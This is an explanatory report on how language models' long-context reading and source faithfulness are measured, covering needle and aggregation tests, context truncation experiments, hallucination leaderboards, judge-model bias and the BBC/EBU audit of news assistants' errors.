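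They applied the method to six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose at every middle position they tested, and average and worst-position accuracy rose for every model. When they trained Vicuna on distractors in search order instead, it came to favour the end of the context, as their account predicts. Training can therefore strengthen or weaken the bias, at least in models of this size.

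Removing the dip did not always make accuracy equal at every position. On the questions used during development, Vicuna's worst score rose from 51.3% to 58.4% and its best from 63.5% to 73.9%. Its average improved by 8.7 points, but the gap between its best and worst scores widened from 12.2 to 15.5 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model. Accuracy at the worst position is more useful to someone who can't control where a fact will appear.

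## Tests of how long the context is

Moving a fact around a context shows whether position matters, but not what happens when the context grows. To test that, researchers keep the question and the relevant text the same and add other material. The result depends a great deal on what they add. Suppose the bakery owner's oven contract becomes part of a much longer file:

- A thousand blank pages add only length.
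- Contracts for a thousand other ovens add length and distractors, because each has its own payment date.
- Ten years of invoices, with a question about the total paid, add more facts to combine.

Many tests change two of these factors at once. For example, fabrication was more common in Roig's longest contexts, but those contexts also contained the most leases.

### How the main tests work

*Needle retrieval* is the oldest and simplest test. Researchers hide one sentence, such as "The alarm code is 4471", in hundreds of pages of essays and ask for the alarm code. The question repeats the words of the sentence, so a model can find it by matching words. Four other tests make the task harder in different ways:

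- In *NoLiMa*, the question and the hidden sentence share no key words. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives an example in which the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Nearly three quarters of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so a wrong answer may reflect a gap in training and not a failure to read.
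- *RULER* varies the number and difficulty of the needles. A model might have to return ten alarm codes instead of one. Other RULER tasks ask questions about a large set of documents.
- *MRCR* uses a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. If the user has asked for a poem about bread on four occasions, the model might have to reproduce the second poem exactly.
- *Oolong* tests aggregation. Given thousands of customer messages, each with a label, the model might have to name the most common label. No single message contains the answer.

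A longer Oolong list has more items to count, so a lower score can't be attributed to length alone. Chroma makes the same point about *GraphWalks*, an OpenAI test in which the context is a long list of one-way links between labelled points. The model has to follow the links outward from a starting point, and a longer context means a larger network to search.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two of RULER's document tasks. As the context grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the easier task and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the harder one.

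### Adding length and nothing else

Du and colleagues tested whether a model could find everything it needed in a long context and still fail to solve a problem. They took ordinary test problems and put the information at the start of the context and the question at the end, with essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word.

Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens in its context, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In a simpler task, the model had to add three of 50 variables whose values were listed in the context. With about 7,000 tokens in the context, its accuracy fell 59 points from 96%, while its recitation score fell only eight points.

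Essays might still distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, the model had to find *x*2 + 46, given that *x*1 is 100 and *x*2 equals *x*1. After 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that *x*2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of *x*2 and could not answer.

Finally, the researchers masked the filler in the two small open models, so the models could take in no information from it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler. They could not mask text in the closed models, so those columns show the results with blank spaces as filler.

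| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School maths problems | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Writing short programs | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

They also tested a Claude model, but its figures for two different tasks are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

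The masked results measure the effect of distance more than length, because the model can't take in the filler, which only widens the gap between the information and the question. Du and colleagues removed that gap in another version by putting the spaces first and the whole problem at the end. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Both distance and length therefore seem to hurt small models, although part of the drop may be a reaction to strange input, since 30,000 consecutive spaces are unlike almost anything in training.

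The paper's title overstates the result for larger models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost little performance, and Gemini improved on the maths problems. The researchers also did not check whether these models could recite the problems, because closed models sometimes refused to, so "perfect retrieval" applies only to Llama and Mistral.

Their remedy, which is easy to try, was to have the model copy out the relevant text and then ask the question again in a new prompt that contained only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most four points on RULER, and nothing on the easier task at 128,000 tokens. The method also depends on the copy being complete, because if the model leaves out clause 12 of the contract, it has to answer the second prompt without that clause.

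### Adding text that resembles the answer

Chroma's July 2025 report tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept the needle and the question fixed while trying eight context lengths and placing the needle at eleven positions. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the needle gave the answer, to write every week. The distractors included advice from a college professor, the *worst* advice from a classmate, and advice that the author no longer believed.

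A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer contexts. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Accuracy also fell faster as the context grew when the wording of the needle was less similar to that of the question, even though the better models answered the same questions well in short contexts.

The models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to abstain when they were unsure, while the GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore cause different problems for a user, depending on whether they omit answers or give false ones.

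The omissions also showed up in a more realistic test, with 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning mode raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, though it did. But the short version also removes distractors and the need to search, so this comparison can't show whether length, distractors or searching caused the errors.

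Other results suggest that the kind of filler matters as well as the amount. All 18 models found the needle more reliably when the researchers had shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when the essays made sense. Chroma also describes *Latent List*, a test of whether a model can track changes to a list in a computer program. Extra instructions that changed the list and then undid the change hurt performance more than ones that only printed text.

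Chroma makes a database that applications use to fetch relevant passages for a model, so it benefits if developers decide not to paste everything into the context. Two of the report's three authors cofounded the company. But the researchers released their code, and their results on distractors agree with those from groups that have no such product. A bigger drawback is that most of the accuracy results appear only as charts, so it is hard to tell how large the drops were.

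### Cutting a long context down

If irrelevant text hurts a model, removing it should help. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested this in August by shortening the same contexts in two ways. One method cut out the middle, whatever it contained. The other identified the text needed for the answer and removed only filler.

The main tests were GraphWalks and *BABILong*, which scatters simple statements about people, rooms and objects through the text of old books. In a typical question, the model reads that John picked up the milk and walked to the kitchen, and has to say where the milk is. The table gives scores out of 100. The full-context column has two figures because Arjmandi ran those prompts once for each method.

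| Test and model | Full context | A quarter left, middle cut | A quarter left, filler cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6, 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| BABILong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3, 32.5 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| BABILong, Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7, 72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| BABILong, GPT-5.5 | 92.1, 93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |
| GraphWalks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.2, 53.8 | 23.1 | 62.1 |
| GraphWalks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0, 70.0 | 27.3 | 70.5 |
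| GraphWalks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0, 70.1 | 29.3 | 66.0 |
| GraphWalks, GPT-5.5 | 67.0, 66.0 | 27.3 | 70.0 |

Cutting the middle of the context badly hurt performance because it usually removed part of the evidence. When a quarter of the context was left, fewer than 1% of the BABILong questions still had all their relevant statements. A researcher who shortened contexts this way could wrongly conclude that models need long contexts, when the problem was that the evidence had been deleted. An application that drops the middle of a long conversation to save space could also delete information the model needs.

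Removing only filler raised the BABILong scores of the two smaller models by 8 and 10 points, and the other changes in the last column were not statistically significant. These tests still don't separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors, since the filler that Arjmandi removed had both lengthened the context and acted as a distractor.

The gains for the smaller models are also open to doubt. A quarter of the BABILong questions had no filler to begin with, yet Haiku scored barely above the 17% it could have got by guessing among the six rooms. The scoring accepted only an exact match on the first line of the reply, so it may have rejected correct answers written as full sentences. If a shorter prompt made Haiku more likely to reply with one word, its score could have risen even if it read the context no better.

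Arjmandi says the larger models' scores stayed flat because they were already at their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but not for Opus 4.7, which scored 72%. The more detailed results for Opus suggest that the number of facts to combine matters more. With 32,000 tokens of context, it answered at least 19 of 20 questions correctly when one statement was enough. On questions that required two statements, it scored 90% with no filler and 35% to 40% at 32,000 tokens. Removing three quarters of that filler did not help, so 8,000 tokens may be enough to cause most of the loss.

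Each of those scores comes from only 20 questions. Opus could do little reasoning before answering, while GPT-5.5 could do more, which may explain much of GPT-5.5's lead.

On MRCR, removing only unrelated turns of the conversation lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by a statistically significant 11 points, even though every copy of the repeated request and its reply remained. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns had provided useful context. On Oolong, where the answer depends on every item, Arjmandi recalculated the correct answer for the remaining items. None of the three Claude models did significantly better or worse with a shorter list. But the margins of error were as wide as ±10 points, and replies were limited to 128 tokens, too few to count thousands of items, so the result is weak evidence about whether aggregation gets harder with length.

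### Scores at a million tokens

The longest contexts tested so far are well below the million-token limit that several developers now advertise. Half of Arjmandi's GraphWalks contexts were under about 68,000 tokens, and half of the BABILong ones were under about 7,000.

The website Agentpedia lists scores for two 2026 models with longer contexts, taken from Anthropic's June system card, the technical report that accompanied Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong points. For example, if the correct answer has ten points and a model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, its F1 score is 80.

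| Model | Following links, 256,000 tokens | Following links, 1 million | Listing parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |

Both models did worse at following links as the context grew, by 12 points for Mythos 5 and 18 for Opus 4.8. Some of the drop comes from the larger network rather than the longer context. The last column helps to separate the two, because it shows how well the models listed a point's parents. To do that, a model has to find every link that leads directly to the point, wherever those links are in the list, but no step depends on an earlier one. Mythos 5 did this almost perfectly at a million tokens, so it could find scattered facts in a context of that size but had more trouble when it had to use each fact to look for the next.

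Tests that ask for a single fact worded like the question are therefore no longer useful for comparing the best models. In 2025 Chroma described scores on basic needle retrieval as near-perfect, and Opus 4.7's results on one-statement questions are consistent with that. Models from 2026 still do worse in longer contexts on tasks that chain several facts together. Distractors also remain a problem for at least some recent models, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's losses among unanswered maths problems showed.

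The GraphWalks scores show the models at their best. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that repeats some of the same figures, Mythos 5 ran at its highest reasoning setting and the scores are averages of five trials. The scores also come from the models' developer and are two releases old. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports only a different test, ProgramBench, in its long-context section, so progress between releases is hard to follow. None of these figures should be used to estimate how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would perform, because other companies trained those models in other ways.

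### What an advertised limit measures

A context limit is the maximum amount of text that a model will accept. Developers can raise it by reducing the memory and computation that long inputs require, whether or not the model uses those inputs well. An ordinary model stores information about every earlier token in every layer, so its memory use grows with the context. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has a limit of one million tokens, instead uses a fixed-size store in 69 of its 93 layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) estimates that this cuts the memory needed for a million tokens from about 2,580 gibibytes to 24. But a fixed-size store has to compress the text, and the memory saving doesn't show which details are kept.

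That paper tests models on texts of up to 768 tokens, not the million its title suggests. Its researchers trained four models of about one million parameters each on a laptop, using texts of 96 tokens. The two that imitated Kimi K3's layers never learned to retrieve anything, probably because the researchers had left out a step that removes outdated stored information. These two scored about 6%, below the 8% expected from random guessing. The researchers accept that the question in their title is still open.

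A model's design can affect how well it handles long contexts. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, where it does no good. Engineers call this an *attention sink*. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets parts of the model output nothing when nothing is relevant. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. After the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the one with the gate scored 58.8 on RULER and the other scored 31.7.

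Claims about long tasks can also cover more text than the context holds. Anthropic says that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". The model can hold only one million tokens at a time, so in such a task it has to work from notes or a shortened record of the earlier text. Doing this well doesn't show that the model can answer a question about any page of a million-token file.

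Thorough tests at the full limit are expensive. The September researchers calculated that measuring recall at eleven positions, with a margin of error of seven points, would take 2,156 inputs of a million tokens each. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, so the inputs alone would cost about $17,000 before any discount for reused text. A company that only wants to know whether a model can find facts in one part of its files could use fewer inputs. By the same calculation, 97 questions give a margin of ten points and would cost about $780 at a million tokens each.

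## Summaries and reports checked against their source

When researchers ask a model about one hidden fact, they know the right answer in advance. They have no such answer key for a summary, because its claims depend on what the model includes, and any of them could be wrong in a way that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a model might give the correct payment date when asked for it but get the maintenance terms wrong when summarising the whole contract. Checking the summary can catch the second error, but someone has to compare every claim with the source.

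### Bad claims and bad summaries

The basic method has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false alone.
2. Label each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it.
3. Report the share of claims that fail, or the share of whole texts with at least one failed claim.

Suppose a model writes this about the bakery's contract: "The contract covers two ovens and lasts three years. The first payment is due on 15 May, and the firm will train new staff for free." The first two claims are correct. The third contradicts the contract, which gives the date as 15 March, and the fourth is unsupported because the contract doesn't mention training. Two of the four claims fail, and so does the summary as a whole. Leaving out the renewal clause affects neither result, because an omitted fact isn't a claim.

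The two shares move apart as texts get longer. If every claim has the same chance *p* of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the share of summaries with at least one failure among *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% chance per claim, 5% of five-claim summaries fail, 18% of those with 20 claims and 63% of those with 100.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose 100 summaries contain 2,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong. If each wrong claim is in a different summary, 20% of the summaries contain an error. If the model misunderstood one article and made all 20 errors in that summary, 1% do. The share of wrong claims is 1% in both cases, so you can't work out the share of summaries with errors from the share of wrong claims, or the reverse, without knowing how the errors are spread.

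### Vectara's test on short articles

Vectara, a company that sells software for building search assistants, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Every model summarises the same articles, and a detection model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1 for agreement with its article. The leaderboard counts each summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

On 12 August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed more than 100 models, with hallucination rates from 0.6% for AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B to 29.9% for Falcon-7B, an older open model. The models received 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and the rates cover the 831 that every model summarised.

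By then the test could no longer distinguish between the better models. Twenty-seven of them scored between 0.6% and 2.0%, and with 831 documents, a score of 1.5% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was years old, scored 1.9%, slightly better than GPT-4.1 and less than half Claude Opus 4.1's rate.

Some of the differences between models may come from summary length. Llama 3.3 70B failed on 4.0% of summaries and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.2%, but Claude's averaged 107 words and Llama's 85. Per 100 words, that is about 3.9% for Claude and 4.7% for Llama, which reverses their order. Length can't explain the largest gaps, because Google's Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words per summary and failed on 18.3% of them.

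### A harder set of articles

In late 2025 Vectara introduced a new test with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, such as a passage from a technical manual on how a chip starts up. The new prompt also tells the model not to infer anything and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length.

| Model | Short articles, August 2025 | Newer articles, late 2025 |
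|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the newer articles. gpt-oss-120b had done better than it on the short articles, so a company that chose between them using those results would have picked the worse model for long or technical documents.

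Vectara found higher failure rates for longer articles, but this doesn't show that the models made more errors per claim. The length rule allows a 100-word summary of a 500-word article and a 4,000-word summary of a 20,000-word one, so summaries of longer articles can contain many more claims, and one wrong claim makes a summary fail. If one claim in 500 is wrong, about 2% of ten-claim summaries fail, compared with 18% of hundred-claim summaries.

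The rates also leave out articles that a model declined to summarise. Vectara therefore reports an *answer rate*, the share of articles a model summarised, and excluded models with a rate below 95% from its list of the best 25. On the short articles, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but an answer rate of 89.5%.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both in its announcement of the newer test. One of its models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the short articles when scored by Vectara's own detector. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the newer test because Vectara keeps the articles private. Keeping them private also prevents developers from training their models on them.

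### Whether reasoning models do worse

Gemini 3 Pro and the other models above 10% in the table all reason before answering, as do Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which also exceeded 10%. But it is unclear whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful, because the short-article results, which allow closer comparisons, are mixed.

| Models compared | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
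| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental versions | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 8.0% | 7.7% |

The first DeepSeek pair has by far the largest gap, but the two models were trained separately, and the gap had disappeared by their next releases. GPT-5 is a cleaner comparison because only the effort setting changed, and it did better with more reasoning.

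Reasoning might still hurt performance on the newer articles, because a model that thinks at length may add conclusions that follow from an article but don't appear in it, which the newer prompt forbids. This is a guess, and testing it would require the same model to summarise the newer articles with reasoning on and off.

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong, ranked GPT-5 with reasoning first among 37 models. But the ranking combines faithfulness with factual accuracy, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 kept to a source.

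### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, includes questions about a document and requests to rewrite it, as well as requests for summaries. Its 1,719 examples use documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and people wrote all the requests. One request is for an explanation of how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who now do that job.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025), each reply has to pass two checks. Model judges first decide whether the reply fulfils the request, then whether the document supports all of it. The first check stops a model from scoring well with short, safe replies that are useless. It also means that a score of 70% doesn't imply a fabrication rate of 30%, since some of the failed replies may be faithful but unhelpful.

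Cheng and colleagues published scores for the second version of the test in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Two newer models scored below their predecessors, Gemini 3 Pro by five points and GPT-5.1, at 50.0%, by almost 20. In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%.

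In December, Google's models held three of the top four places on Google's own benchmark, but by March an OpenAI model was in first place. The FACTS and Vectara scores given here do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

The second version uses the same requests and documents as the first but new judges, which seem to have made a large difference. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists first-version scores of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the new judges, the failure rate roughly doubled for both models, from 12% to 26% for Pro and from 15% to 30% for Flash. The preview may have differed a little from the final release, but probably not enough to explain a change that size in both models.

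### How often detectors agree with people

New judges can double a measured failure rate, so the judges themselves need checking, usually against human labels. FaithBench, one of the newer benchmarks named in Vectara's announcement, consists of difficult summaries that people labelled by hand. The best automatic detector had a *balanced accuracy* of 62% on it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good summaries passed, and random guessing would give 50%.

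That is a poor result, but it comes from cases chosen for their difficulty. A detector would do better on ordinary summaries, because many have no errors and many of the errors that do occur are obvious.

People don't always agree on what counts as an error. FaithBench adds two labels between faithful and unfaithful, "questionable" for unclear cases and "benign" for additions that a reader would probably accept. For example, if an article mentions Paris and the summary calls it the capital of France, the addition is benign. A detector with only two labels has to classify that addition as faithful or unfaithful, and two detectors that classify it differently will report different error rates for the same summaries.

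*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, a method meant to improve on existing detectors. It gives a judge model examples of errors that people have marked in other models' summaries of an article, then asks it to check a new summary of the same article. If three of the earlier summaries confused the same two companies, for example, the judge can check the new one for that mistake. The researchers, several of whom work at Vectara, found that FaithJudge's verdicts agreed with human judgments substantially better than those of existing methods. But people must first label several summaries of each article, so a company can't apply the method directly to a new document.

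### Two judges reading the same sentences

A judge can agree fairly well with people and still produce a false finding. This nearly happened to Kochelka and colleagues in their September 2026 study of whether models write less faithfully when they don't believe their input. Each list of facts had a true version, a version with real names, places or dates swapped in from elsewhere, and a version with invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

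The researchers had two judges, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rate the faithfulness of the same sentences from 1 to 5. Sentences from false lists scored lower than those from true lists by 0.049 points with Kimi K3, about 1% of the scale, and by 0.177 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek V4 Pro, they might have reported that disbelief makes models noticeably less faithful.

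This was hard to foresee at first because DeepSeek came within one point of the human score on 81% of the 540 outputs that the researchers used to adjust the judge's instructions. But on 108 outputs they had set aside, its agreement with people was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for Kimi. Claude Opus 5 agreed with people best, at 0.76, but was too expensive to use on the whole collection.

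Kimi was also biased. It scored sentences from true lists 0.35 points higher than people did, but sentences from false lists only 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the 0.049-point effect Kimi was used to measure. Subtracting it would suggest that models were slightly more faithful to false lists. The human sample is too small and selective to support that conclusion, but the comparison does show that the judge's bias could account for the entire effect.

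Telling the models to treat every listed fact as authoritative and not to correct any changed the average score by only 0.012 points. This fits the view that disbelief had little effect.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If people have checked a sample of a judge's verdicts, their labels can help to correct the overall failure rate. The correction uses two numbers:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of bad summaries that the judge flags.
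- *Specificity* is the share of good summaries that it passes.

The judge flags some summaries correctly and others by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of summaries as unfaithful to their source, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 67 are unfaithful, and the judge flags about 53 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 933 faithful ones, so nearly half of its 100 flags are wrong.

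When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity greatly changes the estimated true rate. The same 10% would mean a true rate of 9.1% if the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, and 4.1% if it were 0.93. A team that has checked only a few dozen good summaries can't tell these specificities apart.

The formula can also show when an assumption is wrong. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag about 5% of summaries even if all of them were perfect. Vectara's detector flagged only 0.6% of the best model's summaries of the short articles, so its specificity on those summaries must have been at least about 0.994. We can't infer the detector's sensitivity from this figure, and if it caught only half of the bad summaries, the true rates could be twice as high.

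A weak judge makes the corrected rate very uncertain. The best balanced accuracy on FaithBench is 62%, which makes the denominator of the correction 0.24. Each one-point difference in the observed rate, whether real or due to random error, then becomes about four points in the corrected rate.

Cheng and colleagues published the accuracy figures needed to correct the results of one of their judges, which checks answers to questions about images for contradictions. Compared with human labels, it flagged 78.3% of the answers that contained a contradiction and did not flag 82.3% of the others. It flagged 35.3% of GPT-5's answers and 42.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers these rates to 29% and 41%, and widens the gap between the two models from 7 percentage points to 12.

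However, the same calculation for Grok 4 Fast gives 99.5%, which is hard to believe when the judge passed 22% of the model's answers. The judge probably makes mistakes at different rates for different models, as Kimi did for true and false lists. A single correction can't fix that, so researchers who want to compare two models need human labels for both.

### Why leaderboards rank the same models differently

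The next table gives the share of outputs that failed each test in 2025. The FACTS column includes replies that didn't fulfil the request. The Vectara figures for the two Gemini models are from preview versions.

| Model | Vectara, short articles | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 6.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% | 54.4% |
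| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 12.5% | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% | Not listed |

Which of two models fails more often can depend on the test. On Vectara's short articles, o3-mini failed about a tenth as often as DeepSeek-R1-0528, but on FaithJudge it failed more often. GPT-4.1 failed less often than Claude Sonnet 4 on Vectara's articles (2.0% compared with 4.5%) but more often on FACTS (54.4% compared with 43.9%).

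These differences have several possible causes. FaithJudge covers answers to questions and text written from data as well as summaries. FACTS requires a reply that meets the request, while a one-sentence summary that leaves out almost everything can pass Vectara's test. The source texts differ in length and difficulty, and the prompts differ in how strictly they forbid inference. Each test also has its own judge, and two judges can score the same text differently. Because the tests differ in all these ways at once, the scores can't show which cause matters most.

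Cheng and colleagues scored omissions separately from contradictions in their image test, using lists of essential facts that people had written for each question. Gemini 3 Pro's answers covered enough of these facts 68.4% of the time and GPT-5's 59.9%. GPT-5 contradicted the facts or the image less often, and would rank well ahead if only contradictions counted. The models' combined scores were almost the same, 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5.

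None of these tests measures errors in commercial products, where software also has to find the right documents. A company choosing a model for its own reports would learn more by running a few candidates on its own files, with the same length limit, and having staff check a random sample of the results. The sample should include summaries that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the errors it missed.

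## Errors found in products in use

In many finished products, software selects what goes into the model's context, whereas a company testing a model on its own files makes that choice itself. A news assistant, for example, searches the web, and the model then answers from the results. Researchers can audit such a product by asking it realistic questions and comparing its answers with the sources it cites.

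A wrong answer can come from the search or from the model. Suppose the bakery owner's search tool finds an old maintenance contract with a 30-day payment term, and the model reports 30 days. The search failed, but the model followed its context. If the tool instead finds the current contract, which allows 45 days, and the model still reports 30, the error is a context failure. The owner sees the same wrong answer in both cases.

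### Journalists checking answers about the news

One of the largest audits so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?"

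Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, background information, the separation of opinion from fact, and added editorial comment. The possible ratings were "no issues", "some issues" and "significant issues". The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

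| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure that news reports usually quote is not a rate of context failures. Its largest component, the sourcing category, covers claims that the cited page doesn't support, but also answers with no sources and false statements about where information came from. An answer with no sources might still match the page the model read.

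Sourcing also explains why Gemini came last. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, a difference that could be due to chance with about 675 answers each.

OpenAI's own figures look much better. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 with web browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in five subject areas, including news. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the audit, and a model rather than journalists checked its answers. The two studies also seem to use different denominators. OpenAI's hallucination rate is normally a share of claims, while the EBU's rate is a share of answers, which rises with the number of claims in each answer.

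OpenAI's later results also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4. Its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each one.

### Wrong source or misread source

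OpenAI's figures and the finding that 20% of news answers had significant accuracy issues do not distinguish search errors from misreadings of the sources found. Individual answers sometimes show which occurred, as in these examples from the EBU study and the Toolkit.

| Answer | What the source contained | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| NATO has 30 members (Copilot) | The same number, in an article from 2023, before Sweden joined | Search |
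| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford (Copilot) | A report of a trial, in an article from 2006 | Search |
| US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini) | The tariffs were a punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking | Reading |
| Police reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration (ChatGPT) | The new investigation began while his appeal was under way | Reading |
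| According to a Georgian broadcaster's site, Elon Musk did not make a Nazi salute (Perplexity) | Nothing on the subject | Reading |

Copilot's NATO answer was faithful to its source and would pass most of the tests in earlier sections. In its answer about Musk, Perplexity treated missing information as a denial.

Readers can detect the clearest context failures without opening the source. In late May 2025, a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April. It cited the same Wikipedia page for both statements, so it had apparently found the date of death and failed to use it.

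Most cases are harder to classify because the journalists could read the page that an assistant cited but not the text that the model had received. The software might have given the model only an extract of the page. If a claim doesn't appear on the cited page, the model may have invented it, remembered it from training, or taken it from another page and attached the wrong link.

The Toolkit has separate categories for unfaithful use of a source, outdated sources and sources that don't contain the claim. But the journalists rated answers on the five broader criteria, so the 20% includes both an answer based on a 2006 article and one that misread a current article.

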